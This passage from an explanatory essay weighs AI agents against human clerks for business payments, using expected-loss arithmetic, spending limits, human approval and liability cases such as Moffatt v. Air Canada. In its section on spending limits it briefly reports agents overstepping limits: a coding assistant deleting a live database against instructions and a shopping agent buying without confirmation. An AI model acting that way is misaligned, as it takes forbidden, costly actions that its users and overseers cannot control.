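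*The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence*, a similar kind of study, found a different result among patients with an eye disease, who cared most about the error rate and whether there was a second checker. They cared little whether a person or an AI made the decision, and hardly at all which of them did the checking. One explanation is that hiring involves judging a person, while these patients were thinking about who should read a test result. If that is right, people may object much more to an agent that decides benefit claims than to one that enters invoices, even at the same error rate.

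### Counting what the errors cost

The third view is that a company should compare expected losses after checks, and set separate limits on the worst errors. Expected loss is the probability of an error multiplied by the average harm it does, summed over kinds of error. For one kind of error, it is

N × p × (1 − c) × h,

where N is the number of items, p is the raw error rate, c is the share of errors that the checks catch, and h is the average loss from each error that remains. Here is a comparison with invented figures for 10,000 payments:

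| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before checks | 30 | 10 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% |
| Errors left | 6 | 6 |
| Loss per remaining error | £50 | £400 |
| Expected loss | £300 | £2,400 |

The agent makes a third as many errors as the clerk, but they cost eight times as much. Even the residual error rate does not show this difference, because it is 0.06% for both. The difference could arise if the clerk mostly mistypes small amounts, which suppliers soon report, while the agent occasionally pays the wrong company and records the payment so neatly that nobody questions it.

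An agent that matched the clerk's 30 errors would have an expected loss of £7,200. To match the clerk's expected loss of £300, it could make at most 1.25 errors in 10,000 payments, one twenty-fourth as many as the clerk. But this conclusion depends on the 40% and the £400. The next table changes both and keeps the agent's errors at ten.

| Share of the agent's errors caught | Errors left | Expected loss at £50 each | At £150 each | At £400 each |
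|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | £300 | £900 | £2,400 |
| 80% | 2 | £100 | £300 | £800 |
| 95% | 0.5 | £25 | £75 | £200 |

The agent beats the clerk whenever the loss per remaining error is below £30/(1 − c), where c is the share of the agent's errors that the checks catch. This threshold is £50 if the checks catch 40% of the errors, £150 if they catch 80% and £600 if they catch 95%.

Including wages can reverse the result again. If the clerk spends a minute on each payment and earns £15 an hour, 10,000 payments cost £2,500 in wages. If the agent costs 2p a payment, it costs £200. Adding the expected losses gives £2,800 for the clerk and £2,600 for the agent, so the agent is slightly cheaper despite its expensive errors. This is the strongest form of the parity argument, but it counts a pound saved by the company as equal to a pound lost by a supplier.

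The numbers this method needs are hard to get. Few companies measure what their checkers catch, and the average loss may depend on a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A seller who chooses the figures can also make almost any agent look good. However, a company usually needs to know only which side of the break-even point it is on. If it has tested its checks and knows that they catch at least 80% of the agent's errors, it only has to judge whether a typical remaining error costs more or less than £150, which is much easier than estimating the cost exactly.

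An average also hides the worst cases. A certain loss of £1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £1 million have the same expected value, but only the second could bankrupt a small company. To deal with this, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability average and score it separately, as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They treat safety as a hard constraint, so good performance elsewhere can't make up for any decline in it. They take the idea from industries such as aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

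### Recoverable payments and spending limits

The error rate that an agent needs depends heavily on what the company lets it do. In the first comparison, the agent could match the clerk only with 1.25 errors or fewer in 10,000 payments. Suppose the company now holds every payment for two days before sending it, and recovers seven-eighths of the money that it would otherwise have lost. The average loss falls from £400 to £50, and the agent can make ten errors and still match the clerk. (This ignores the cost of staff time and of paying suppliers two days later.)

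A spending limit helps when a few large errors account for most of the loss. The £400 could be an average, with nine errors in ten costing £50 and the tenth costing £3,550. If the agent needs a person's approval to send more than £500, a £3,550 error can happen only if that person misses it.

But a limit on each payment does little to stop a repeated fault. If one fault sends 3,000 payments of £400 to the wrong accounts, the company misdirects £1.2 million without any payment exceeding the £500 limit. A daily limit of £20,000 would stop the agent after 50 such payments. If someone notices the problem within two days, the company can't lose more than £40,000, whatever the agent's error rate.

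The bank or the payment software should enforce these limits, because an agent might not follow an instruction. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

### What human approval is worth

Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents need to be more reliable the more independently they work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews everything it does, but unacceptable without that review. The more errors the reviewer catches, the less reliable the agent needs to be.

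Suppose the company adds an approver who spends 20 seconds on each of the agent's 10,000 payments. At £15 an hour, this costs about £830. People inspecting spreadsheets caught 60% of errors on average. If the approver catches the same share of the six errors that the other checks missed, the expected loss falls from £2,400 to £960, a saving of £1,440, which is well above the cost. If the approver catches only 30%, the saving is £720, which is less than the cost. The approver would need to catch about 35% of the errors for the company to break even.

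Approving only the large payments would be better value. If they make up a tenth of the total and contain all the £3,550 errors, checking them costs about £83 and saves almost £1,280 at the same 60% catch rate.

Approvers may catch much less than 60% of errors if they trust the system too much. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* describes a pilot study in which radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, some with AI suggestions and some without.

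| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 61% |
| Radiologists with AI | 65% |
| AI suggestions alone | 73% |
| Radiologists when the AI was right | 78% |
| Radiologists when the AI was wrong | 28% |

The radiologists did slightly better with the AI's help than without it, but they would have done even better by accepting every suggestion. They reached the right answer in only 28% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and made a mistake in 22% of the cases where it was right. Over-trust may not explain all the AI errors they missed, because the AI was probably wrong more often on difficult images. Reading mammograms is also very different from approving payments, but an approver who caught 28% of an agent's errors would fall below the 35% needed to justify the cost in the example above.

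Adding approvers won't necessarily help either. Three people let the Revlon transfer through because they shared the same false belief. Making reviewers accountable for the result may do more. Besanson and Todeschini cite experimental evidence that people using automated advice check more and make fewer errors when they are explicitly accountable for accuracy. A company can also measure how often the approver catches errors, instead of guessing 60%, by slipping a few false invoices into the queue each month and counting how many the approver stops.

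### Who bears the loss

Companies have tried to avoid responsibility for their AI systems' errors, so far with little success. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

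Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for it. Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

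The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it rested on negligence. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its system thoroughly might have a better defence. But later rulings and laws have mostly favoured holding companies responsible. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

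California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

The United Nations adopted UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) as a template for national laws. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system, even if the result was unexpected. If an agent orders 1,000 boxes of paper instead of 10, the company can't escape the order just because it didn't expect it. An optional article would help the company if it couldn't reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. A supplier who has received an order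 for ten boxes every month for years would probably have to ask whether the company meant to order 1,000.

Consumers who use their own agents have less protection. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that US rules on transfers from consumers' bank accounts presume that a payment is authorized if the consumer gave the agent login details for making payments, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer wanted. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses the electronic-transactions law that 49 US states have adopted, under which an agent can probably make a binding purchase without human review. It adds that people can cancel a transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. But the wording enacted in Massachusetts covers only errors that a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing the wrong quantity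 into a shop's automated system, so it may not help a shopper whose own agent ordered too much.

A company that has to compensate a customer may try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Whether it succeeds will depend largely on their contract. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports lawyers' warnings that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. Developers can also face claims directly. A US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Cases in which one company's agent deals with another's were still emerging in June 2026.

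Customers may bear the loss even when the law is on their side. Moffatt spent 15 months recovering C$650.88, and many people would have given up. A company that counts only the compensation it pays will therefore underestimate the expected loss, and may accept an agent it would reject if it counted customers' losses too.
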